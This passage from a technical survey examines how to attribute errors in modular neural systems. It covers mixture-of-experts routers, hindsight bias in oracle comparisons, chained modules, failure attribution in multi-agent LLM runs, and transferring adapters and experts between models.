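Yoon and colleagues trace the problem to the signal that the router receives in training. Let C be the loss on the next token, sⱼ the router's score for expert j, gⱼ the expert's weight, Eⱼ(x) its output and h the weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs. The gradient for the score is

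∂C/∂sⱼ = gⱼ ∇C · (Eⱼ(x) − h) if expert j was selected, and 0 if it was not

Here ∇C is the direction in which a change in h raises the loss fastest. If a selected expert's output differs from the blend in a direction that lowers the loss, training raises the router's score for that expert. An expert that the router did not select computes no output, so there is no evidence of whether it would have helped. The mixtures of 1991 did not have this problem, because every expert ran on every case.

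Load balancing can make a neglected expert run more often, but it doesn't indicate which tokens would benefit, because it depends only on how much work each expert gets. The router does get some indirect information, since it scores every token with the same table of weights. What it learns about an expert from the tokens that use it carries over to similar tokens.

### Retraining only the router

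If routing errors cause some of the loss on hard tokens, changing the router alone should reduce that loss. Yoon and colleagues tested this by updating only the last layer's router, which has less than 0.001 per cent of the model's parameters. For each token with a loss above 0.1 (the model gave the correct token a probability below about 90 per cent), they sampled alternative routes and found the one with the lowest loss. If that route had a lower loss than the current one, training raised the scores of experts found only in the better route and lowered those of experts found only in the current route, with larger changes for larger differences in loss.

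Yoon and colleagues trained on about 2,200 correct solutions to MATH problems. They then tested Qwen3-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b on 60 AIME problems and 30 HMMT problems, with 160 attempts at each problem. They measured pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts is correct. Both models scored slightly higher after the update for most values of K, and the 95 per cent confidence bands did not overlap for some of them. The paper presents the scores only as curves and calls the shifts small.

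Those bands cover chance variation between individual attempts, but not the choice of problems or the variation between training runs. The only comparison was also with the original model. Ordinary further training of the same router on the same solutions might have produced a similar gain, in which case the search for better routes would have added nothing.

The update also recovered very little of the gap that the first experiment had measured, although some of the loss can be repaired through the last router. On the same texts, the standard route was now the best on 1.9 per cent of fragile tokens, up from 0.6 per cent, but the gap on those tokens widened from 19.2 to 21.9 points. The average probability of the next token across all three groups stayed at about 90 per cent. Choosing the best sampled route every time would have raised it to about 94 per cent.

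### The gap to ideal routing

Two papers from 2025 report larger gains from adjusting several layers. *C3PO* (Li, Li and Zhou, April 2025) estimates how well a model could do with ideal routing. For each test question, it adjusts the router's weights by gradient descent to make the correct answer more likely, leaving the experts unchanged. The paper calls the result the oracle.

C3PO is meant to approach the oracle's performance without knowing the answer. It finds the three most similar questions in a reference set that the model already answers correctly, and adjusts the router's weights so that the model does well on those. It changes the weights only for the last token of the question, and only for the 20 highest-scoring experts in each of the last five layers. Because it repeats this adjustment for every question, it takes six to seven times as much computation as ordinary use.

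In November, the same researchers described a cheaper method in *Routing Manifold Alignment Improves Generalization of Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2025). It retrains the routers once, on 49,000 examples, and leaves the cost of using the model almost unchanged. Besides the ordinary loss, training penalises differences between the routing of an example and that of similar examples that the model got right:

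penalty for example i = Σ Wᵢⱼ ‖rᵢ − rⱼ‖²

Here rᵢ and rⱼ are the routing weights for two examples, and Wᵢⱼ is larger the more similar the examples are.

Both papers report a gap of 10 to 20 points of accuracy between actual and ideal routing. The table shows averages over six tests for C3PO and eight for Routing Manifold Alignment.

| Method and model | Original | With the method | Oracle | Gap in points | Share of gap recovered |
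|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3PO, OLMoE | 69.9 | 79.2 | 85.2 | 15.3 | 61% |
| C3PO, DeepSeekMoE | 66.4 | 74.4 | 80.8 | 14.4 | 56% |
| Routing Manifold Alignment, OLMoE | 67.6 | 76.2 | 81.1 | 13.5 | 64% |
| Routing Manifold Alignment, DeepSeekMoE | 66.6 | 74.7 | 80.0 | 13.4 | 60% |
| Routing Manifold Alignment, Qwen3-30B-A3B | 74.0 | 79.5 | 83.8 | 9.8 | 56% |

The C3PO paper states that the method captures around 93 per cent of the oracle's accuracy (79.2 against 85.2), but the unmodified OLMoE already captures 82 per cent. The share of the gap between the unmodified model and the oracle that the method closes is more informative.

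Recovering more than half of the gap without the test answers is good evidence that changes to routing can prevent many errors. It is weaker evidence that the original routers caused those errors, because both methods add information from similar solved questions. In the C3PO study, showing OLMoE similar solved questions in the prompt, without changing the router, raised its average from 69.9 to 73.7. In the later study, ordinary retraining of OLMoE's routers raised the average from 67.6 to 71.6. The penalty accounts for most of the remaining gain, but it works only with suitable neighbours. With randomly chosen neighbours, the average was 67.8.

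The number of layers may explain why Yoon and colleagues saw so much less improvement. When Li and colleagues applied the penalty to a single layer of OLMoE, the average rose only to between 69.1 and 69.7, but it reached 76.2 when they applied it to the last five layers. The tests also differed. Most of Li and colleagues' tests used multiple-choice questions, where a change at the last token can directly alter the answer.

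The oracle is harder to interpret because someone who knows the correct option and can adjust many routing weights may be able to steer the model towards it whether or not the experts contain the relevant knowledge. Running the same procedure with a wrong option as the target would be a useful control. If that succeeded about as often, the gap would mostly measure how easily routing can steer the model.

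### The advantage of hindsight

A module may produce the best result on a particular input by chance. Researchers who compare problem-solving programs faced this problem before it arose with language models. They often measure a collection of programs against a "virtual best solver", which uses the fastest program on each problem. Cameron, Hoos and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Bias in Algorithm Portfolio Performance Evaluation*, considered a collection of identical copies of one program whose running time is random. Choosing between the copies cannot help, but if the running time follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 700 seconds, the fastest of 20 copies takes only 35 seconds on average. This false advantage grows with the number of copies.

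They then ran 21 real programs 50 times each on 50 logic problems. Choosing the fastest single run for each problem gave an average penalised time of 5,961 seconds. Choosing the program with the best average on each problem gave 8,367 seconds, and always using the best single program gave 21,350. About 15 per cent of the apparent advantage of choosing a program for each problem was therefore false.

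The same bias affects systems that route questions between whole language models. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (Chen, 2026) distinguishes a router that must commit to one model from an oracle that counts a question as solved if any model's recorded answer is correct. In a follow-up, *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026), asking one model three times produced at least one correct answer about as often as asking three different models once each. An engineer who looked only at the three different models might have mistaken the benefit of extra attempts for a benefit of better routing.

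Scoring the choice on fresh samples reduces the bias. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) examined an oracle that decides how many answers to sample for each problem before taking a majority vote. The oracle seemed to improve accuracy by 14 to 17 points over a single answer. Choosing the number with half of the samples and scoring it on the other half lowered the oracle's accuracy by 2.2 to 2.6 points, and a further check estimated the full overstatement at 4 to 5 points.

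Running the same route on the same text gives the same probabilities, so in the experiment by Yoon and colleagues the luck comes from the text. Suppose a sentence can continue equally well with "so" or "thus". One route gives "so" a probability of 60 per cent and "thus" 40 per cent, and another route does the opposite. Whichever word the solution contains, one of the routes gives it 60 per cent, while a route chosen in advance gives it 50 per cent on average. Choosing the route in hindsight therefore gains 10 points that no router could gain, because a router must choose before the next word exists. Yoon and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overstate the room for improvement when the next token was a lucky sample.

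The routing error therefore needs a further split. Let L* be the average loss of the best possible router that sees only the input:

average routing error = [average L(chosen) − L*] + [L* − average of min Lᵢ]

A better router can remove only the part in the first bracket. The part in the second bracket is the advantage of choosing modules in hindsight. It is never negative, because no router can pick a module whose loss is below the lowest loss on that input. Nobody knows L* exactly, but testing a retrained router on new inputs can show that at least some of the error is avoidable.

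The second part may be large. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) compared 21 methods of routing questions between language models on five benchmarks. Many reached similar accuracy, far below the oracle, and more training data or larger routers helped only modestly. The paper attributes this to the router having to predict whether a model will succeed before the model has produced any output. Routers inside a model have somewhat more information, since they read representations from earlier layers, but they too choose before the selected experts run.

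### When several experts share the work

When a router picks only one module, there is no doubt about which module produced the answer. A router that blends several experts decides both which ones to run and how much weight to give each, and it can get one decision right and the other wrong.

*Beyond Routing* (Li, 2026) separated the router's errors from the experts' errors in OLMoE by keeping the eight selected experts and changing only the weight given to each. One test gave all the weight to each expert in turn and compared the model's loss on the text that followed. The expert the router scored highest was the best choice in 17.2 per cent of cases, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance. The correlation between the router's scores and the experts' measured usefulness was 0.03. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, which selects six experts, the top-scoring expert was the best choice in 12.5 per cent of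 cases on one kind of text and 16.7 per cent on another, compared with 16.7 per cent by chance.

These comparisons also rely on hindsight, and Li tested whether anything could predict the best expert in advance. A small network trained on the measured results did hardly better than the router, with a correlation of 0.036, and using it raised the loss. Training a small network to set the weights by minimising the ordinary language-modelling loss worked better. It lowered OLMoE's loss by 0.15 on Wikipedia text but raised it by 0.017 on general web text. After training on both kinds of text, it lowered the loss by 0.19 on Wikipedia text and by only 0.005 on web text. Better weights can therefore reduce errors without changing the experts or which ones run, although most of this gain was on Wikipedia text.

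Dividing the blame among the experts is harder. *Learning to Orchestrate Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* (2026) removes one component at a time, measures how much the loss rises, and uses the results to train the router. An engineer could use the same measure to look for a harmful expert, whose removal would lower the loss. But if two experts push the model towards the same wrong answer, and either is enough to cause it, removing one leaves the answer wrong, so each looks harmless. The size of an expert's contribution to a feature also does not show whether the expert is at fault, since a large contribution may be correct.

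### Faults that begin in earlier layers

A router can also choose badly because its input is already wrong. Each layer adds to the representation that later routers receive, so a faulty expert in an early layer can change the routing in much later layers.

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, measured how often a router's choices change because its input has changed. They studied models made by combining the weights of several specialised versions of a model into one. This merging changed 26 to 54 per cent of the sets of experts that routers chose for tokens. To find out why, the researchers gave the original router the merged model's input, and gave the merged router the original input. In 78 to 97 per cent of the changed cases, the new input alone was enough to change the choice and the new router alone was not. The reverse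 was true in less than 2 per cent. Attributing a changed choice to a fault in the router would therefore usually have been a mistake.

A different choice need not do any harm. The experts that entered and left a set had very different outputs, with an average cosine similarity below 0.1 even for the most similar pair. But the blended outputs of the old and new sets had an average similarity of 0.90 to 0.98, where 1 means the same direction. Wang and colleagues therefore define routing failure by its effect on a task, compared with a stated alternative:

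recoverable loss = average of [loss with the current routing − loss with the alternative routing]

All the other parameters stay fixed. Naming the alternative makes the claim testable, whereas "the best possible route" is something nobody can compute.

The researchers checked the method by scrambling the router's scores in OLMoE and then restoring the correct choices. Restoring them recovered 12.5 to 14.8 points of accuracy on science questions when four of the 16 layers were scrambled, and 27 to 33 points when all 16 were. Scrambling a single layer did not reliably lower accuracy, so even a badly faulty router may have no visible effect on the answers. Giving merged models the original models' routes did not reliably improve accuracy, though other routes might have helped.

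Even a successful recovery does not establish the original cause, because better routing in a late layer might make up for a fault in an early expert. Yoon and colleagues changed one layer at a time, so their results also do not show whether errors in different layers add up or cancel out.

### Possible repairs and original causes

A router and its modules affect each other's training, so the part that an engineer can repair may not be the part that caused the error. Suppose the router starts sending slanted 4s to expert 2, although expert 3 already classifies upright 4s well. Expert 2 learns to classify most of the slanted 4s correctly, and expert 3 is never trained on any. When expert 2 later misclassifies a slanted 4, expert 3 does no better, so the test counts this as a module error. But an early routing decision caused the error, and sending slanted 4s to expert 3 from the start might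 have prevented it.

A slow module can also cause a routing error. If expert 3 learns slowly at first, the router may learn to send it few 4s. Expert 3 may later become good at 4s from the few it still receives, while the router keeps sending most of them to expert 2. In the test, this counts as a routing error, although it began with expert 3's slow learning.

*Learning to Orchestrate Vision Foundation Models for Multi-Task Dense Prediction* describes the experts' adaptation to the router as an advantage of joint training, because the experts learn to largely compensate for the router's early mistakes. This adaptation also makes errors harder to diagnose, because it hides the router's mistakes inside the experts.

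An engineer can decide whether to repair the router or the modules by testing each repair on a separate copy of the network. The engineer trains only the router in one copy and only the modules in the other, using the same additional data, then compares the copies on new inputs. Suppose the original network makes 100 errors on those inputs, and retraining the router removes 40 while retraining the modules removes 70. The total exceeds 100 because either repair can fix some of the same errors. For those errors, the engineer can choose the repair that uses fewer resources.

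## Assigning blame when modules work in a chain

In many systems, each module works on the output of the one before it. An error can pass from one module to the next, and a later module can hide it, cancel it or make it worse, so dividing the blame between a router and its modules is not enough.

Suppose a car has one module that estimates the distance to the vehicle ahead and another that converts this distance into the time until a collision. The first module's distances are always 20 per cent too short. The second module was trained on those distances, so it learned to multiply them by 1.25 before dividing by the closing speed. If the vehicle is 50 metres away and the closing speed is 10 metres per second, the correct time is 5 seconds.

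| | Distance from module 1 | Time from module 2 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 40 m | 5.00 s | none |
| Module 1 corrected | 50 m | 6.25 s | 1.25 s too long |
| Module 2 corrected | 40 m | 4.00 s | 1 s too short |
| Both corrected | 50 m | 5.00 s | none |

The original system is right only because the two faults cancel. Correcting the first module makes the final answer worse, so an engineer might blame the corrected module.

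An error can also leave the car's decision unchanged. If the car brakes whenever the time falls below 3 seconds, all four versions make the same decision at 50 metres. At 28 metres the true time is 2.8 seconds, but the version with only module 1 corrected gives 3.5 seconds, so the car does not brake.

### When retraining does not help

Retraining the second module on the corrected distances would solve this problem. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, show that retraining is not always enough. They split the avoidable error of a two-module chain into three parts:

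- Upstream error remains even with an ideal second module, because the first module's output lacks information that the second needs.
- Downstream approximation error arises when the second module's design is too simple to make full use of that output.
- Downstream estimation error arises when the second module has too little data, or training too imperfect, to find the best version its design allows.

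A more accurate first module can increase the whole system's errors. For example, suppose two detectors examine 100 images that contain pedestrians. One misses 30 and the other misses a different 20, and neither ever gives a false alarm. A final module that accepts a detection from either one misses none of the images. An engineer then replaces the first detector with one that misses only 20 images, the same 20 that the second detector misses. The system now misses those 20, and retraining the final module cannot help, because both detectors give the same output for them as for an empty street.

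Wu and colleagues found such effects in a system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of camera images. One module estimates depth from how far each point shifts between the two images, and separate detectors use its estimates. A new depth module reduced the average error in the shift from 1.28 to 1.21. But after retraining, the car detector's average precision, a score out of 100 for finding objects without false alarms, fell from 39.9 to 38.8, and the score of a second type of detector fell from 33.6 to 32.8. The new depth module was more accurate within 20 metres but less accurate beyond that, where most of the cars were.

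The pedestrian test counted only people within 20 metres, so the new module should have helped, but one detector's score fell from 34.4 to 27.6. Wu and colleagues traced this to the detector's training data, which included distant pedestrians with noisier depth estimates. When they trained the detectors only on nearby pedestrians, both types did better with the new depth module than with the old one. The upgrade therefore exposed a fault in the depth module's training objective in the car test and a fault in the detector's training in the pedestrian test.

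### Modules with names

Blame would be easier to assign if each module had a stated job. Neural module networks, which Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, build a new chain of named modules for every question about an image. A language parser chooses the modules and their order from the question's grammar. For "Is there a red shape above a circle?", the chain works as follows:

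1. One module highlights the red shapes in the image, and another highlights the circles.
2. A module named "above" shifts the second set of highlights upwards.
3. A module named "and" keeps only the areas that both sets highlight.
4. A final module checks whether anything remains and answers yes or no.

*Learning to Reason* (2017) later replaced the parser with a trained network that predicts the chain. It gives the example "is there an equal number of balls and boxes?", which requires finding the balls, finding the boxes, counting each and comparing the counts.

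Training uses only the correct final answers, so nothing forces the module named "red" to find red things. Andreas and colleagues call the modules' names "a notational convenience". They expected the module to learn to find red things because it appears in every question about them. On questions about coloured shapes, their network answered 90.6 per cent correctly, compared with 65.3 per cent for an earlier design. The maps they inspected also looked as expected.

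The modules mattered less on photographs. Alone, they scored 42.7 per cent, while a network that read only the question scored 48.8 per cent. The full system combined the modules' answer with a guess based on the question and scored 54.8 per cent. A correct answer from the full system therefore does not show that the modules worked.

Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues (2020), in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks*, tested whether modules are faithful, meaning that each module's output is what a person would expect from its name. In their main test, a network had to decide whether a sentence correctly described two photographs. In 536 examples, people drew boxes around the objects that each module should have selected, and the researchers compared these boxes with the modules' choices. They supplied the correct chain of modules for each sentence so that a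 parsing error could not count against a module.

A network trained only on final answers was right 71.2 per cent of the time, almost as often as a network without modules (71.7 per cent). But its modules' outputs had an F1 score of only 0.11, where the best possible score was 0.89. For the sentence "All the dogs are black", the network correctly answered "false" even though its "find" module had missed one of the dogs.

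Subramanian and colleagues made three kinds of change:

- They simplified the "count" module. The original could see the image features, so it could do some of the work meant for "find" and "filter". One replacement only added up the probabilities from the previous module, and another also allowed for overlapping boxes.
- They hid the rest of the sentence from each module. In "red car", the network's representation of "car" can already include the colour, so "find" may pick out only red cars and leave "filter" with nothing to do.
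- They first trained "find" and "filter" on other images with known correct outputs.

| Version | Accuracy | F1 of module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Original "count" | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| "Count" that adds probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| "Count" that allows for overlaps | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with other words hidden | 67.3% | 0.33 |
| The same, with "find" and "filter" trained first | 69.6% | 0.36 |
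| All three changes | 68.7% | 0.47 |

Together the changes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points and raised the F1 score to about half the maximum. Results on questions about written passages were similar. Training some modules on their intended outputs reduced a measure of module error from 11.2 to 6.5, and the answers became slightly more accurate. Removing a module that could answer directly from the passage also made the others more faithful, but lowered the answers' F1 score from 63.5 to 60.8.

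Faithful modules did not always generalise better to new kinds of question. On photographs, the least faithful network tended to generalise best. But on text, when Subramanian and colleagues trained networks on questions about maximums and tested them on questions about minimums, training the modules' outputs raised the score from 32.3 to 78.3.

These results make it risky to blame a module just because its output does not match its name. The "find" module missed a dog without causing a wrong answer, and correcting it might disrupt a "count" module that had adapted to its errors, as in the car example.

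### Simulating a repair

An engineer can assign blame without relying on the modules' names by correcting one module's output and rerunning the rest of the chain. In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) did this with a three-component system that captions photographs. A visual detector listed words that might describe the image, a language model wrote 500 possible captions from those words without seeing the image, and a reranker chose the caption that best matched the image.

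Paid online workers corrected each component's output for 1,000 images. The researchers fed the corrections back into the system, and workers judged the new captions.

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Visual detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The system's designers had expected a better detector to help more than a better reranker. The full set of corrections for the experiment cost $1,850, much less than finding out by building three better components.

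Some corrections made captions worse. In one case the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers removed the word, the language model produced a caption about a person instead, because it gave a low probability to a teddy bear wearing glasses. Correcting only the words for activities lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent.

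The gains depend on what the workers could correct. For the language model, they could only remove bad captions, which limited its gain. For the reranker, they looked at the image and chose among its ten best captions, so they could also avoid mistakes that the first two components had made. The table is therefore useful for planning, since it shows which of these repairs would help most, but it does not show where the errors began. The gains are also for nearly perfect repairs, and a real reranker would recover only part of the 15.8 points.

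Nushi and colleagues say their method requires each component to have a clearly defined input and output, both of which people can understand.

### Teams of language-model agents

A language-model agent works through a task by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code. When several agents work in a chain, failures are hard to trace because one run can contain over a hundred steps, although both requirements seem easy to meet when agents pass messages in ordinary language.

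Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built the Who&When benchmark from 184 failed runs of 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, the task is to identify the agent responsible and its decisive error, which they define as the earliest mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling the runs. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their own labels and settled those cases by discussion.

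A language model that read the whole log was best at naming the agent at fault. It was right in 53.5 per cent of cases on average, compared with about 21 per cent for random guessing. A model that checked each step in turn was better at naming the step at fault, and was right in 14.2 per cent of cases, compared with about 12 per cent for random guessing.

By October 2026 the results were much better. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), using the language model GLM-5.2, reached 72.3 per cent accuracy in identifying the agent at fault and 52.7 per cent in identifying the step. It first maps which steps use information from earlier ones, then traces suspicious steps back to their sources and forward to their effects. In one failed run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent overlooked the film *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and the answer given at step 19 was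 five instead of six. The method correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error.

Most of the progress in identifying the step came from this tracing rather than from a better language model. When GLM-5.2 only read the whole log, it identified the right agent in 62.5 per cent of cases but the right step in only 17.9 per cent. Deng and colleagues also used their diagnoses to improve a system that writes reusable instructions for agents, raising its accuracy on later tasks by 6 to 15 points.

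Finding the step that caused a failure is still harder in longer runs. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) used a similar method with the older model GPT-4o. The method found the right step in 50.0 per cent of runs from automatically designed systems, which have at most ten steps, but in only 32.8 per cent of runs from a hand-designed system, which have up to 130. With three newer language models, accuracy on the short runs was about 10 percentage points lower, so the method may be tuned to GPT-4o.

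### What the labels measure

A method can score well on such a benchmark without analyzing what went wrong. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends comparing every method with rules that ignore the content, such as always naming the last step. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that each benchmark it examined had a weakness that let a simple predictor match or beat GPT-4.1 without checking any step against another.

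Who&When Pro, a larger successor, has more reliable labels. According to *ReCast* (2026), its creators produced 12,326 failed runs by inserting a single error into a successful run and keeping the result only if the run then failed. Deng and colleagues identified the correct step in 80.3 per cent of a sample of 300 text runs. But GLM-5.2 scored 69.7 per cent just by reading the log, compared with 17.9 per cent on the original benchmark. Inserted errors may therefore be much easier to spot than natural ones.

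Researchers also disagree about which step to blame. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failure step as the earliest one after which no continuation could succeed. Suppose one agent copies a price wrongly at step 3, and another pays the wrong amount at step 8, which nobody can undo. Zhang and colleagues would blame the first agent, because correcting step 3 would have prevented the failure. Under the definition in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, the second agent is responsible, because the run could still have succeeded until step 8. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that many failures have several plausible causes and that a benchmark should accept more than one.

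### Rerunning the agents

For Who&When, experts judged what would have happened if an agent had acted differently, and Liao and colleagues' method has a language model make the same judgement. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about the cause of a failure needs an actual rerun from a saved state. Researchers must also check that they have restored this state exactly, including the position in any random number stream the run uses.

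*CausalFlow* (2026) replaces one step, reruns everything after it, and blames the step if at least one of several replacements leads to success. But agents act partly at random and may succeed on a second try without any correction. If a rerun succeeds by luck 28 per cent of the time, at least one of three reruns will succeed by luck 63 per cent of the time.

Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, correct for this luck. Their agents work in a simulated office for an online shop, where they handle refunds, recalls and damaged stock. A second language model reads a failed run, chooses a step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the state just before that step, apply the replacement and let the original agent continue five times. They then do the same with the agent's original action:

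causal repair = success rate with the replacement − success rate with the original action

The subtraction matters because rerunning the original action from a randomly chosen step succeeded 27.7 per cent of the time. On 62 failures, Grok 4.7 had the highest causal repair of 13 language models, at 51.3 points. The differences between models were too small to rank them reliably, and five of the failures could not be repaired by any model.

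In one failed run, the agent's success depended on what each model changed. Seven models replaced a faulty email at step 43, and the agent then succeeded in all five attempts, compared with one in five with the original email. Another model changed a refund amount at step 42, and the agent then failed every time, although it had succeeded in three of five attempts with the original amount.

Canale and Soulis also scored the models by how often they chose the step that most other models chose. GPT-6 Astra came first on this measure but eighth on causal repair, so agreeing with other models about where a run went wrong is a different skill from repairing it. As with repairs to routing, a successful repair does not identify the original cause.

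### Conditions for sound blame

Sound blame depends on three conditions: engineers can see what each module passes on, they have a standard for judging it, and they can rerun the system with one part replaced. The systems described so far meet these conditions to different degrees:

| System | Visible outputs | Standard for each module | Rerun with one part replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning system | Words and captions | People's judgement | Yes |
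| Neural module network | Selected objects or text | The name, which training may not enforce | Possible |
| Who&When | Messages and actions | Experts' judgement | Not used for the labels |
| ReplayRCA | Actions and their results | None, only the final outcome | Yes |
| Experts in a language model | Lists of numbers | None | Yes |

Without visible outputs, an engineer cannot tell whether a module made an error or received one. Canale and Soulis report that *Seeing the Whole Elephant* found that researchers attributed errors better when they had complete run records. With a standard for each module, the engineer can tell a correct replacement from one that only compensates for another fault. In the car example, multiplying the distance by 1.25 gives the right time, but only because the distance is wrong. The rerun then shows whether a module's error affected the final answer.

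Even with all three, replacing one part at a time can miss errors when either of two mistakes is enough to ruin the task, as in the earlier example of two experts that each looked harmless. Testing every combination would reveal the problem, but ten modules have 1,024 combinations. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses Shapley values, which average the effect of correcting a step over the possible orders of correcting all the steps. If two agents each make such a mistake, the task succeeds only after both are corrected. Each agent is corrected second in half the orders, so each gets half the blame.

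## Moving, replacing and adding modules

A module that has learned a skill in one network can supply it to another only under three conditions:

- The new network must give the module inputs in the form it received during training.
- The module's outputs must suit the parts that come after it.
- The router must learn when to call the module, unless a person decides that in advance.

Matching inputs and outputs is difficult because the numbers inside a network have no fixed meaning. Suppose one language model marks plural nouns with the first number in its residual stream and past-tense verbs with the second, while another model does the reverse. A module that reads the first number and promotes "are" over "is" would work in the first model, but in the second it would promote "are" in response to past-tense verbs. Models trained from different random starting weights can differ in this way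 even when they perform equally well.

*New LoRA Skills Should Read but Never Write*, a 2026 paper on combining adapters, describes a similar ambiguity within a single module. A LoRA adapter adds ΔW = BA to a table of weights, where A and B are much smaller tables. Doubling every number in A and halving every number in B leaves ΔW unchanged, so the adapter works as before. But a new module that reads the numbers passing from A to B receives values twice as large.

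The usual solution is to start all the modules from the same base model and change as little of it as possible. *GRAFT* (2026) points out that methods for selecting and combining adapters assume a shared base. When *GRAFT* moves an adapter to a different model, it uses the old adapter only as a starting point for further training.

Even a module that fits perfectly may contain nothing useful to transfer. In the digit classifier whose experts each give one fixed answer, only the router has learned anything about handwriting. Moving the expert that answers "4" to a network that reads postcodes would add only a constant, which an engineer could have written by hand.

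One expert per digit is the easiest division to understand, but a less tidy one may transfer better. For example, an expert that handles 0, 6, 8 and 9 because it has learned to find closed loops could also help a network that reads letters such as "a", "b" and "d". Subject labels can also be ambiguous and carry human biases, which is partly why Wang and colleagues avoided them when training EMO.

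### Recombining languages and tasks

Pfeiffer, Vulić and colleagues (2020), in *MAD-X*, combined language modules with task modules on top of XLM-R, a model trained on 100 languages. They froze XLM-R, so every module received inputs from the same base. In each layer, a language adapter computes

U · ReLU(D · h) + r

Here r is the output of the layer's feed-forward network, h is a rescaled copy of it, D shrinks the list from 768 numbers to 384, and U expands it again. A task adapter has the same form and takes the language adapter's output as its input. To find names in Quechua text without any labelled Quechua examples, the method works as follows:

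1. Train one language adapter on English text and another on Quechua text, by hiding words and having the model predict them.
2. Keep the English adapter fixed and train a task adapter on English sentences with labelled names.
3. Replace the English adapter with the Quechua one and keep the task adapter.

Another pair of small adapters, also swapped with the language, adjusts the vocabulary at the model's input and output. Pfeiffer and colleagues tested all pairings of 16 languages. The average F1 score for finding names was 38.2, against 32.6 for ordinary fine-tuning of XLM-R and 29.8 for task adapters alone. Each language added about 8 million parameters, or 3 per cent of the model.

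Later results were less encouraging. In *The Impact of Language Adapters in Cross-Lingual Transfer for NLU*, Kunz and Holmström (2024) tried the same swap on three tests of language understanding, using two multilingual models, XLM-R and mBERT. The table shows average accuracy in per cent.

| Language adapter | XLM-R | mBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced with the target language's | 72.6 | 62.7 |
| Source language's kept | 70.2 | 64.8 |
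| Removed after training | 71.0 | 59.8 |
| Never used | 72.6 | 64.9 |

Replacing the English adapter with the one for the target language was no better on average than never using language adapters. The worst result was on judging whether one Arabic sentence followed from another, where the swap cut mBERT's accuracy from 62.7 to 38.7 per cent. Guessing gives 33 per cent. With XLM-R, the swap helped most in Swahili, raising accuracy on the same task from 59.0 to 65.2 per cent. A language adapter may add little when the base model already handles the language well, but that does not explain why the Arabic adapter lowered accuracy so much.

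A more recent method builds adapters for languages that have none. *Typologically Informed Parameter Aggregation* (Accou and Poelman, 2026) averaged the weights of existing language adapters, counting those for languages with similar grammar, sounds and scripts more heavily. The adapter for Catalan, for example, draws most on Italian, Spanish and Greek. Across five tasks and 234 languages, the method's average score was 54.1, compared with 45.4 for MAD-X using the closest available adapter for any language without its own, and 43.1 for an unweighted average of all the adapters. However, early tests with Gemma and Qwen, which are newer kinds of language model, did not give strong results.

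Whole layers of a language model can serve as modules. Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, trained one copy of a model on English mathematics and another on general text in Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. They then combined the first and last layers of the language copy with the middle layers of the mathematics copy. Averaged over four models and three languages, the combined model solved 21.5 per cent of mathematics problems in the target language, compared with 20.4 per cent after training on both kinds of data together and 19.0 per cent for the original models. The gain is small, but it shows that layers trained separately can work together when they start from the same model.

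### Turning separate models into experts

Branch-Train-MiX builds a mixture of experts out of complete language models. Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, started from Llama-2 7B and followed three steps:

1. Make three copies of the model.
2. Train the copies separately on mathematics, computer code and Wikipedia.
3. Put the feed-forward networks of the three copies and the original model side by side as experts in each layer. Average all the other weights, including those for attention, add a router, and train the result on all the data together.

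The averaging relies on the assumption that attention varies less between subjects than the feed-forward networks do. The joint training repairs any damage from the averaging and trains the new router to decide when to call each expert. Freezing the experts during this last step hardly changed the results, so they needed little further training.

The finished model averaged 47.9 over tests of mathematics, code, knowledge and reasoning, compared with 40.7 for the original and 44.5 for a dense model trained on the same data. But the mixture used about 11 billion parameters per token and the dense model only 7 billion. A fairer comparison is with a mixture of the same size that started with four identical experts and trained them all together. It scored 47.3 with slightly more computing time. Separate training therefore gave only a slightly better model, but it processed more than twice as much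 data in about the same computing time, because the copies did not have to exchange updates.

The router did not always send text to the expert named for its subject. Without a load-balancing loss, it used the mathematics expert heavily and the code expert hardly at all. Adding the loss brought the code expert back into use. In short training runs, it also raised the score on a programming test from 19.5 to 27.4, but the score on school mathematics problems fell from 34.6 to 29.8. With the loss, the router sent much of the text in those problems to the code expert and the original model's expert, and used the mathematics expert more on competition problems.

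Before the models were combined, training on the mathematics data had also raised scores on two programming tests, from 12.8 to 25.0 and from 20.8 to 33.6, and lowered the score on a trivia test from 58.5 to 37.1. Although the division into subjects is easy to understand, the skills inside the modules do not follow it.

### Modules that a data owner can withdraw

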